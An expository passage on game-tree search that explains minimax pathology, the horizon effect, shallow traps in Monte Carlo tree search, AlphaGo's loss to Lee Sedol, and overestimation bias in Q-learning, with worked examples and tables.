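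These three explanations are compatible. Each relies on a property that alone removes the pathology in a model, and chess has all three properties, with similar neighboring positions, sudden endings and evaluators that give finely graded scores. Beal's endgame data weaken Pearl's claim that real games have too little similarity, but a three-piece endgame is a poor sample of chess as a whole.

### How often it happens in real games

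Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the competing accounts together by varying several properties of artificial game trees at once. Three turned out to matter most:

- the branching factor, or number of moves per position, because minimax keeps one score out of many at each level;
- local similarity, or how closely the true values of neighboring positions agree;
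- granularity, or how many different scores the evaluator can give.

Pathology was more likely and more severe with many moves, little similarity and few possible scores. The number of possible scores matters because each round of minimax removes extreme scores from the tree. If there are only a few at the start, soon only two are left, and the search behaves like Beal's win/loss model. In Pearl's game, for instance, a leaf two moves from the end has four squares, so its count of 1s can take only five values. Luštrek's real-valued model also becomes pathological when its scores are rounded coarsely enough.

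Nau and colleagues then looked for pathology in real games, and Zuckerman and colleagues report the results. In two chess endgames, deeper search helped overall but made decisions worse in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. In the 8-puzzle, a one-person game of sliding eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, 19.7% of positions were pathological. The African board game kalah, in which players sow seeds into pits and capture them, was pathological throughout when the number of available moves per turn was high enough. It was the first real game to show consistent pathology, though the researchers had altered its rules. They fixed the length of the game, let players "move" from empty pits to keep the number of options constant, and removed the extra turn that a player can normally earn. The fixed length also removes early endings, which Pearl thought were important.

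The 8-puzzle result shows that pathology does not require an opponent. It also occurs in pathfinding, where a program repeatedly searches a limited distance ahead and then moves. Luštrek tested a pathfinding algorithm on maps from commercial computer games and found that pathology was common but not very strong. It had two causes. The program corrected its distance estimates as it went along, and these corrections worked best with short searches. It also took as many steps between searches as it had looked ahead, so with a short horizon it searched more often and could change course sooner. Neither cause involves taking a minimum or maximum of bad scores.

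Researchers disagree about which evaluators prevent pathology in single-agent problems. *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on pathfinding, contrasts two earlier findings. Luštrek found that pathology disappeared on small artificial trees if the evaluator never overestimated the distance to the goal and its estimates stayed consistent from step to step. Sadikov and Bratko found that pessimistic estimates prevented pathology in the 8-puzzle. The paper adds that neither finding applies well to pathfinding.

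### Depth and learned evaluators

A neural network that outputs a decimal number can give many different scores, and the positions it evaluates in chess or Go closely resemble their neighbors. On the three-factor account, deeper search should therefore usually help such a network, despite the large number of moves. Recent backgammon results are consistent with this. Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, trained a network entirely by self-play and measured its error rate at three search depths, alongside the program GNU Backgammon. The error rate is 500 times the average loss per decision, in units of the stake, as judged by the strong commercial program eXtreme Gammon.

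| Lookahead after each candidate move | PureTD | GNU Backgammon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 2.21 |
| 1 ply | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 2 plies | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Both programs improve with every ply of lookahead, and the weaker evaluator gains far more in absolute terms. Lookahead also helped GNU Backgammon in actual games against PureTD, which played without it. GNU Backgammon lost 0.085 of the stake per game with no lookahead, lost 0.027 with one ply, and won 0.021 with two.

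However, unlike plain minimax, these backgammon programs average over the 21 possible dice rolls between moves, which cancels some of the evaluator's errors before the next maximum or minimum. The lookahead was also short, and error rates averaged over 1,000 games can hide individual positions where the extra ply led to a worse move. The results therefore show that depth helps these learned evaluators overall, as it does in chess and Go, but they do not rule out local pathology like that in the chess endgames. Monte Carlo tree search also averages, but it can be pathological in a different way.

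### Searching only where it reduces error

If pathology affects only parts of a tree, a program could stop early in those parts and search deeply elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues designed error-minimizing minimax to do this. For every position, the program calculates a win/loss verdict and the probability that the verdict is wrong, once by searching and once by applying the evaluator directly. It keeps the verdict with the lower probability of error, along with that probability.

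Suppose again that the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, and that the program searches two plies with two moves at each turn. After the first move, both of the opponent's replies appear to lose for the opponent, so the search scores the move as a win, with a 19% chance of error. The evaluator, applied directly to the position after the first move, also scores it as a win, but with only a 10% chance of error, so the program uses the 10% figure. The second move appears to lose, with a 9% chance of error. The program therefore scores the current position as a win, which is wrong only if both moves actually lose. The probability of that is 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%, compared with 17.3% if the program had kept the 19% figure for the first move.

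Zuckerman and colleagues tested the method on Pearl's game with eleven moves left and an evaluator that was wrong 20% of the time. At depth 7, the method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. On the dependent version, with the evaluator that counts winning squares, the two methods did about equally well. In the altered form of kalah, the method beat minimax at every depth they tried, across 10,000 random starting positions at each depth.

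These comparisons give both methods the same depth, which favors the new one. Error-minimizing minimax has to visit branches that alpha-beta pruning would skip, so ordinary minimax can search deeper in the same time. In a game without much pathology, that extra depth is likely to help more than minimizing error does. The new method also assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent, but an evaluator that misjudges a position tends to misjudge the positions after it too. Finally, the method requires an estimate of how likely each score is to be wrong, which the researchers set to a constant 20% for kalah by trial and error.

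Choosing the correct move more often may not win many more games. In 1983, Nau tested an alternative to minimax that treats scores as probabilities of winning and multiplies them instead of taking minima and maxima. It avoided pathology in Pearl's game and chose the correct move significantly more often than minimax, but it won only slightly more than half of a 3,200-game tournament against minimax.

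## The horizon effect: losses postponed beyond the search depth

In Nau's and Beal's models, the evaluator's errors are random, and deeper search makes decisions worse on average. Chess programs of the 1960s and 1970s had a more predictable fault. A program about to lose a piece would often give up other material first, gain nothing, and still lose the piece.

Programmers had reported such moves since 1952, but the fault had no name until Hans Berliner called it the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) attributes it to an interaction between the evaluator and the rule that ends the search. A program that searches five plies ahead treats the score after the fifth ply as final, so a loss on the sixth does not count. If giving up a pawn delays the loss of a piece from the fourth ply to the sixth, the search counts only the loss of the pawn.

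Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, described two forms of the horizon effect. In the negative form, a program postpones an unavoidable loss beyond the search depth. In the positive form, it takes a gain too early because a better one lies beyond the search depth, or it times its moves so that a gain it cannot keep appears on the last ply.

### Two pawns for a knight that is lost anyway

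Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, describes an endgame from tests of commercial chess computers in 1983. The computer, playing Black, has a king, two pawns and a knight against White's king and bishop. The knight is stuck in the corner on h1. Black should give it up, because the king and two pawns can win without it. If a pawn is worth 1 point and a bishop or knight 3, Black is 2 points ahead but will be 1 point behind after losing the knight.

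White could take the knight at once but moves the king one square away instead, to f3. White now needs two moves to capture the knight, and these fall on the second and fourth plies of the computer's search. If Black makes the correct move and advances the king, a four-ply search finds the loss of the knight and returns −1. If Black pushes a pawn to c4, White's bishop takes it on the second ply, White's king comes back on the fourth, and the search stops with the knight still on the board. That line scores +1, so the computer gives up the pawn. Two moves later it gives up the other pawn in the same way. White can then take the knight, and the game is a draw because a king and bishop cannot force checkmate.

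The table shows how the choice depends on search depth. It assumes that the evaluator counts only material and that White moves directly toward the knight, except to take each pawn that Black offers.

| Search depth | Black's best score, keeping both pawns | Black's best score, giving up pawns | Computer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | +2 | +1 | keep both pawns |
| 4 plies | −1 | +1 | give up one pawn |
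| 6 plies | −1 | 0 | give up both pawns |
| 8 plies | −1 | −2 | keep both pawns |

A two-ply search keeps the pawns because it doesn't reach the capture of the knight. Searches of four and six plies reach the capture, but they also find pawn sacrifices that delay it beyond the search depth. At eight plies, Black has too few pawns to delay it that far. In this position, searching deeper therefore makes the decision worse at first and better later.

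White's strange king move was necessary for the trick. According to Friedel, if the king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have found the loss unavoidable and played the winning move.

A program can lose more this way than the piece was worth. Each new search starts from the current position and ignores pawns already lost, so losing one more pawn always looks better than losing a knight. UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1997) describes a program that searches seven plies and gives up pawn after pawn until the lost pawns are worth more than the knight. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

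### Gains taken too early

One of Berliner's examples of the positive effect is an endgame in which White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn close to promotion. If White advances the pawn immediately, Black has to give up a knight for it. A program searching three plies finds this gain of material and advances the pawn. White then has to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. White could instead have prepared the pawn's advance with two bishop moves, which Black could not have prevented, and won a new queen.

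In another example, the evaluator gives White a bonus for a knight on a central square, but Black can chase the knight away with a pawn on the next move. A five-ply search keeps the bonus by having White exchange pawns and then rooks, which takes four plies, and move the knight to the center on the fifth. The search ends before Black's pawn can move, so the program starts the exchanges to gain an advantage that will last one move.

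Berliner attributed the mistake with the promoting pawn to missing knowledge rather than to the search. He thought the program needed to account for the possibility that a gain it had found might be available later in a better form, and that searching a few plies deeper would not necessarily make it do so.

### How it differs from minimax pathology

In the knight endgame, the evaluator counts the material correctly in every position but systematically leaves out the capture that comes next. The search also creates the positions in which this error matters. Black gives up the pawns only because of the search, so the positions that follow would hardly ever occur in sensible play.

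The search itself therefore helps to satisfy condition E, that nothing corrects the inflated score before it reaches the decision. Capturing the knight would correct the score, but the search compares many move sequences and selects one that delays the capture until after the last ply. The maximum at Black's turns then carries the inflated score to the root, as condition D requires.

Searching a few plies deeper usually fixes a particular case. Friedel shows another 1983 position in which Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs then sacrificed four pawns to save the rook and only drew. A modern engine wins the position even with a thousandth of a second per move. But extra depth does not remove the cause. A program can also delay a loss with checks and threats that give up nothing, and a longer series of these delays can postpone the loss beyond the reach of a deeper search.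 The Chessprogramming wiki quotes a 1992 encyclopedia article in which the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

### Quiescence search

The usual remedy is to apply the evaluator only to quiet positions, where no capture is about to change the material. When a quiescence search reaches the normal depth limit, it continues with captures, and sometimes checks, but no other moves, until the position is quiet. At each turn, a player may also decline to capture and accept the current score, since nobody has to make a losing capture.

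In Berliner's best-known example, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and the program, playing White, searches three plies. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black attacks it with a pawn on c4, and the bishop takes that pawn. Without quiescence search, the program stops there and evaluates White as a pawn ahead. Quiescence search extends the line to include Black's recapture, which reveals that White loses the bishop.

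The program then finds a different line in which White offers a pawn in the center, Black takes it, and the bishop retreats to b3 on the third ply. No capture now wins the bishop, so the quiescence search counts the loss of only one pawn. Black's next move will be the same pawn push to c4, but the quiescence search leaves it out because it is not a capture. On the following turn, White gives up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. The two sacrifices lose 3 points in total, as much as White's bishop is worth, and Black can still trap it.

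Including more kinds of moves in the quiescence search would catch more of these threats, but the program runs that search at every leaf, so each added kind multiplies the work. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules throughout the search instead of switching to captures at a fixed depth. It kept the tree small by examining few moves per position and often searched ten plies deep, when the best programs searched about five. It solved many tactical problems but did not play good complete games.

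### Search extensions

A program can also search some lines beyond the normal limit, commonly when there is a capture or a check, or when one move is much better than all the others. Extensions for the last reason are called singular extensions, and the line of programs that led to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used them.

If too many moves qualify for extensions, the tree can grow explosively or the search may never end. UC Irvine's lecture notes describe a way to guarantee that it ends. The program counts depth in fractions of a ply, such as 1/24. An ordinary move uses 24 units, and a capture with a 12-unit extension uses 12. A four-ply budget of 96 units covers four ordinary moves or eight captures. Every extension is smaller than 24 units, so every move uses part of the budget.

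Greenblatt's 1967 chess program used a more targeted check. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program extended that line by two plies to see whether the advantage survived. This takes little computation because it deepens only one line, and it would expose the false rescue of the bishop above. Berliner pointed out that it works only against threats the opponent can carry out in one move. If the threat takes two moves, the extended line still ends too soon.

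### Shallow traps in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) has no fixed depth limit, but it can miss a loss well within the depth it reaches. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied this in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), using UCT, an early form of MCTS without a policy prior. They define a level-*k* trap as a position, reached by the player's own bad move, in which the opponent can force a win within *k* plies. A plain minimax search of *k* + 1 plies always detects such a trap.

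Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues took positions from 200 grandmaster games and found that about 12% of those 47 plies into the game contained a trap at level 5 or below. They expect such traps to be rare or absent in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board and one move seldom ends the game.

They then let UCT examine about as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. On their scale, −1 is a certain loss, so the move into the trap should score close to −1. Each row of the table comes from one chess position.

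| Trap level | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the losing move below its best move in all four positions, so these results do not show it falling into a trap. But the gaps at levels 5 and 7 are tiny. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that a search that can barely distinguish a forced loss from a good move will also struggle with less extreme mistakes, such as losing a piece.

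One possible explanation was that UCT had visited the losing move too rarely. A test of this started the search inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 3, the score quickly fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7, it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 win. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time more than five plies deep in the level-5 trap, and nearly 95% of its time more than seven plies deep in the level-7 trap. It followed promising lines far into the game and overlooked a short forced loss. Its averaging also hides such losses. If one of 35 replies wins at once for the opponent, the others lead to even positions, and the search visits all of them equally, the average is only −0.03.

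A shallow trap therefore differs from Berliner's horizon effect because its refutation lies within the depth that the search reaches. Condition E holds because the search visits the refutation too few times. More simulations should eventually correct the score, since UCT's values converge to the minimax values, but ten times minimax's effort was often not enough. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) later showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that more UCT search can make decisions worse in some artificial games.

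These experiments predate neural-network evaluators. AlphaZero's success against Stockfish shows that shallow traps do not prevent MCTS from playing excellent chess. A good policy prior can direct simulations toward the opponent's strongest replies, and a value network can learn to recognize some lost positions without searching them.

### AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with learned networks, lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that the program held a strong position for the first half of that game, the fourth. Lee then played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

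In NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, says that AlphaGo's value network put its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that this estimate "dived" at move 87. The network therefore overrated the position for about eight plies of actual play, and the search did not correct the estimate in time to prevent the mistake.

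Google reported that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. If AlphaGo's policy prior for the move was that low, the search would have given it very few visits before Lee played it. With AlphaZero's selection formula and $c = 1.25$, the exploration bonus for such a move is only about 0.01 after 10,000 visits to the position. But a low prior would not explain AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, because Lee had already played move 78 and AlphaGo was searching for a reply. A good reply may have existed. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) reports that Redmond, a top professional who reviewed the game, was convinced that move 78 did not work.

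DeepMind did not settle on a single cause. A forum thread started by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, includes notes on a talk that DeepMind's Aja Huang gave in June 2016. In his slide on the game, Huang asked whether the cause was the horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree, or a weak value network that had seen too few similar positions in training. Both could be true, because a search needs to reach the answer only if the network misjudges the positions before it. Neither explanation requires AlphaGo to have chosen moves because they postponed a loss, as the chess programs did in Berliner's examples, so the game is at most a loose example of the horizon effect.

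Huang also said that the latest version handled the position correctly. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, discussed such persistent evaluation errors, which the team called "delusions". The team collected 100 positions that produced them and tried many remedies. In *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver says the way to correct them was more reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from its own mistakes. Such a collection contains only known delusions, however, and researchers later discovered that KataGo, which also learned by self-play, badly misjudged groups of stones arranged in a loop.

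## Maximum, average and prior: how scores reach the decision

Condition D requires a backup rule that carries inflated scores to the root. Chess programs traditionally took minima and maxima of leaf scores, while AlphaZero averages them. Silver and colleagues argued in 2017 that averaging makes a deep network usable as an evaluator. They wrote that such a network represents positions better than a handcrafted formula but may also make spurious errors. They argued that averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel these errors, while minimax carries the largest ones to the root.

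Their match against Stockfish could not show how much the averaging contributed, because the two programs differed in evaluator, search and hardware. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a longer match. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, although it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. They suggested that it made up for the lower speed by concentrating on the most promising moves. A good policy prior could focus the search in this way under either backup rule.

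### When errors cancel

Errors cancel in an average only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose that every leaf below a move has the same true value and that each score has an error with standard deviation 1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two leaves. The average of $n$ scores then has an error with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

As $n$ grows, the second term approaches zero but the first remains. The optimizer's curse, by contrast, weakens as errors become more correlated. The table compares the two rules for 100 leaves with normally distributed errors.

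| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Average overestimate by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

When errors are independent, averaging is far better than taking the maximum, although the table overstates the problem for minimax because the minima at the opponent's turns pull scores back down. When errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the typical error. Neighboring positions probably share much of the network's error, so averaging may cancel only a modest part of it in practice. The most dangerous errors affect most positions below one move and few positions below the others.

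AlphaGo Zero had another way to reduce shared errors. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, but a network's errors may differ between orientations. The program randomly rotated or reflected the board before each evaluation, so the search averaged over different biases. AlphaZero dropped this step because chess and shogi lack these symmetries. The step would not help with an error that persists in all eight orientations.

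### Too high and too low

Averaging also introduces its own error, because it counts moves that a good player would never make. Suppose a player can choose among three moves, worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to that player. The position is worth 0.6, because the player can choose the best one. Suppose also that the evaluator's score for each move is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability.

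| Backup rule | Average score of the position | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.675 | +0.075 |
| Average with equal visits | 0.433 | −0.167 |
| Average with 80%, 15% and 5% of visits | 0.565 | −0.035 |

The maximum is too high because of the optimizer's curse, and the equal average is too low because it gives two thirds of the weight to inferior moves. As a search concentrates its visits on the best move, the average approaches that move's score, so the two rules give more similar results.

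*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) built this transition into the backup rule, which starts as an average and gradually turns into minimax as the number of simulations grows. Coulom's program scored leaves by playing random continuations. More continuations from the same position give a more reliable score, so it makes sense to trust the maximum more as they accumulate. But a neural network returns the same value every time it evaluates the same position, so further simulations help only by reaching other positions, where the network may be wrong in the same way.

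The average's bias matters when it is larger for some moves than for others. Suppose one move leads to a position with one winning continuation (worth 1) and nine losing ones (worth 0), while another leads to ten continuations worth 0.5 each. If the search visits all continuations equally, the winning move scores 0.1 and the other scores 0.5. The search has to send more than half of the winning move's visits to its one winning continuation before that move has the higher average. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) warns of this problem in crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Tactics matter more in crazyhouse than in ordinary chess, and one missed tactic usually decides a game between programs.

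### Minimax programs with learned evaluators

Minimax can work very well with a learned evaluator, at least in chess and with a small, fast network, so it does not always amplify a network's errors as badly as the argument for averaging implies. Stockfish adopted a neural evaluator in 2020 that runs quickly enough for alpha-beta search, and it has remained one of the strongest chess engines. The record in 2017 had seemed to support the argument, because chess programs that used neural networks with alpha-beta search could not compete with those that used handcrafted evaluators. But the handcrafted evaluators were also much faster.

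Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained one value network the AlphaZero way and another by a simpler method, in which the target for each position is the highest score available one move ahead. They then ran minimax with each network to increasing depths in Connect Four, without a policy prior, and compared its play with a perfect solver's. Both networks benefited from deeper search.

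The simpler method also produced more accurate values. In Hex on a 7 × 7 board, a player that just picked the highest of up to 49 scores beat AlphaZero, which ran 512 simulations per move, with an average result of 0.38 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In Connect Four it lost narrowly, with an average of −0.09. Boige and colleagues suggest that errors may partly cancel because the players take turns, so an overestimate for one player is an underestimate for the opponent one ply earlier. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

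In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, the same one-move method lost to an AlphaZero-type program with 200 simulations per move. But the one-move method's values produced stronger play when combined with that program's search. More selective search was therefore still useful in these larger games, even with values trained on maxima.

*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering 22 games. It centers on best-first minimax, which grows its tree one line at a time, as MCTS does. At each step, the search follows the highest-scoring move for each side to the edge of the tree, scores the new positions there, and updates the scores above them using minima and maxima instead of the averages MCTS uses.

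Best-first minimax can correct an overrated leaf quickly. It expands the leaf because its score is high, then replaces that score with one based on the positions after it. In MCTS, the original score stays in the running average, and its influence shrinks only as visits accumulate. But best-first minimax has no exploration bonus, so it may never return to a good move that starts with a low score.

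Each method played about 2,700 matches per board game against a standard best-first minimax program, using many learned evaluators and 10 seconds per move. Two versions of MCTS, one with random playouts and one with the learned evaluators, did significantly worse than the minimax methods in all 22 games. The best method on average was a variant of best-first minimax that plays the move it has selected most often instead of the one with the highest final score. It came first in 17 games, and a form of alpha-beta that examines only a few moves per position came first in the other five. With one second per move, the variant came first in every game.

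Cohen-Solal likens the variant's choice of move to a vote, since each selection means that the move looked best at that point in the search. A move whose score jumps near the end of the search because of one overrated leaf has few votes. The result therefore supports taking the maximum score inside the tree, but not automatically playing the highest-scoring move at the root.

However, the comparison is not a fair test of AlphaZero. The MCTS tested had no learned policy prior, which AlphaZero uses to guide its search. The evaluators were also trained with a method that uses best-first minimax, so they may suit minimax better. The results show that strong play with learned values does not require averaging, but they do not show that AlphaZero would play better without it.

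### When averaging misleads a perfect evaluator

Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a family of games to find out whether MCTS can be pathological. Every position is either a win or a loss for the player to move. In a losing position, every move loses. In a winning position, one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability $\gamma$, called the critical rate. When $\gamma = 0$, no move is a mistake, and when $\gamma = 1$, only one move in each winning position keeps the win.

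They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT, which has no policy prior, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. The evaluator drew its scores from the real distribution of Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. At $\gamma = 1$, larger budgets led to worse decisions regardless of the number of moves per position, the strength of the exploration bonus or the version of the evaluator. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a strong exploration bonus, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the effect almost disappeared.

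These failures do not depend entirely on evaluator error. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that at $\gamma = 1$, UCT can be pathological even if the evaluator is perfect, provided the exploration bonus is large enough to spread visits evenly across the tree. Comparing the share of won positions below a winning move with the share below a losing move shows why. Their formulas imply that $d$ plies below the two moves, the difference between the shares is

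$$\left(1 - \gamma + \frac{\gamma}{b}\right)^d$$

where $b$ is the number of moves per position. At $\gamma = 1$ with two moves, the shares are 100% and 50% after one ply, 50% and 25% after two, and 37.5% and 31.25% after four. With ten moves, the difference is only one percentage point after two plies. An evenly spread search therefore measures how the game would go if both players moved at random, and random play soon erases the advantage of having made the right move.

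With a perfect evaluator, a program that looked only one ply ahead would find the winning move, so the extra search causes all the harm. Lookahead pathology can therefore occur without condition A. The five conditions describe one way it can arise, and averaging over bad moves is another.

For a search of 100 positions, the theorem requires an exploration constant of about 330, far above ordinary values of around 1. In the experiments, pathology appeared at much lower values, although with perfect evaluations it still required strong exploration.

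It is less clear whether real games resemble these. In samples of chess positions, Nguyen and Ramanujan found critical rates above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of cases. But they treated any advantage in a deep Stockfish search as a win and any disadvantage as a loss, so many small inaccuracies in level positions counted as decisive mistakes. Chess also mixes positions with very high and very low critical rates, while each artificial game has the same rate throughout.

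Minimax search with alpha-beta pruning was also pathological in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above, although its evaluator gave finely graded scores. UCT showed almost no pathology on small versions of Pearl's board-splitting game, the classic case of minimax pathology. Averaging can thus prevent pathology in one family of games but not in another.

### The prior as a restraint

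AlphaZero does not spread its visits evenly, because its exploration bonus is proportional to the policy prior. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of visits it gives to the moves approximate the solution of a simple optimization problem. Let $P$ be the prior, $Q(a)$ the search's score for move $a$, and $y$ any way of dividing the visits among the moves. The solution is

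$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_y \left[\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, y)\right], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of visits so far, $|A|$ the number of moves and $c$ the exploration constant. The first term rewards high scores. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

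Each new visit goes to the move that would increase this objective fastest. If the scores stay fixed, no move's share of visits differs from the exact solution by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, or about 4 percentage points with 35 moves and 800 visits. In a real search the scores keep changing, so the visit shares match the exact solution less closely.

UCT solves a similar problem with a uniform prior. Its penalty pulls the search toward visiting all moves equally, which ruins its decisions in the win/loss games. A good learned prior instead pulls the search toward sensible moves. The strength of the penalty also affects the backup rule. For a related penalty, *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) describes a range of rules, from a weighted average when the penalty is very strong to the maximum when there is none.

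### How the restraint weakens

Once there are more visits than moves, $\lambda_N$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many visits make the penalty about ten times weaker.

Suppose a position has a sound move and a bad one, and the prior gives the bad move a probability $p$ of 1%. If the search gives an unvisited move the same score as the favorite, the selection formula first picks the bad move after about $1/p$ visits, here 100. If the prior were 0.01%, this would take about 10,000 visits. Longer searches therefore try moves with lower priors, as condition C requires.

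Now suppose that the evaluator overrates the bad move. The program plays it once it has more than half of the visits. Setting both shares to one half in the solution above gives the lead in score that the bad move needs:

$$Q_{\text{bad}} - Q_{\text{sound}} = 2\lambda_N(1 - 2p)$$

With $c = 1.25$ and scores from 0 (loss) to 1 (win), the required lead falls as follows.

| Visits | Lead the bad move needs |
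|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 800 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0024 |

If the bad move's score stays 0.1 above the sound move's, the prior prevents the mistake at 100 visits but not at 800. The number of visits needed to overcome the prior scales with the inverse square of this lead, so an error half as large needs about four times as many visits to change the decision.

The fading penalty also lets a search correct a bad prior. If the unlikely move really is better, the same calculation gives the number of visits needed to discover this. Extra visits do harm only if a move's false lead persists as they accumulate. A lead caused by an isolated error at one leaf usually disappears, but one caused by an error shared by most positions below the move can persist while the penalty shrinks, and the search then eventually plays the move.

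Visit counts also temporarily limit the effect of a high score. When a search finds a high-scoring leaf, it may need many more simulations before the move leading there has the most visits. Grill and colleagues consider this delay a weakness and tried using the exact solution, which responds immediately. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, choosing actions this way made little difference with 5 simulations per move and no noticeable difference with 50. The delay therefore seems to have done little to protect or harm the program in that game.

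The prior may also stop counteracting an error as training continues. AlphaZero trains its prior to match the search's visit shares, so if the search keeps choosing an overrated move, that move's prior rises. Only evidence from outside the search, such as game results, can then reveal the error.

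## How training makes value functions too optimistic

The examples so far have mostly assumed that an evaluator's errors average zero, but some training methods produce values that are too high on average. These methods take the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, and train the network to reproduce it.

The best-known of these methods is Q-learning. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent (the program that acts) tries an action, it receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Q-learning then moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

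$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Only the reward and the new state used to compute the training target come from experience. The rest is the network's own estimate of future reward. Training on such estimates is called bootstrapping.

### One update

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much bias one update adds. Suppose that the new state offers $n$ actions with the same true value, and that each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest error is below $x$ only if all $n$ errors are, which has probability $\left(\frac{x+\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\right)^n$. Averaging over this distribution gives

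$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i e_i\right] = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The target is too high by $\gamma$ times this amount.

If five actions are all worth 0.5, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, the estimates might be 0.54, 0.43, 0.58, 0.48 and 0.47, which average 0.5. The correct target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but Q-learning uses 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.522. Over many such draws, the largest error averages 0.067, so the target is 0.06 too high on average.

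The bias disappears if one action is better than the rest by more than $2\varepsilon$, because the maximum is then always that action's estimate, whose error averages zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more bias in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games, where few moves are.

The bias does not require errors to be independent or uniformly distributed. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but are not all zero, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where $C$ is the mean squared error. For the five estimates above, this lower bound is 0.027, and the actual excess is 0.08.

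### Many updates

Once the network has learned an inflated value, it uses that value in the targets for earlier states. Thrun and Schwartz followed the bias back along a path to a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before. Let $c$ be the average largest error and $b_k$ the bias $k$ steps before the final action. Then

$$b_k = \gamma\,(b_{k-1} + c), \qquad b_0 = 0$$

With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as before, the values come out as follows.

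| Steps before the final action | True value, γ = 0.9 | Learned value, γ = 0.9 | True value, γ = 0.95 | Learned value, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

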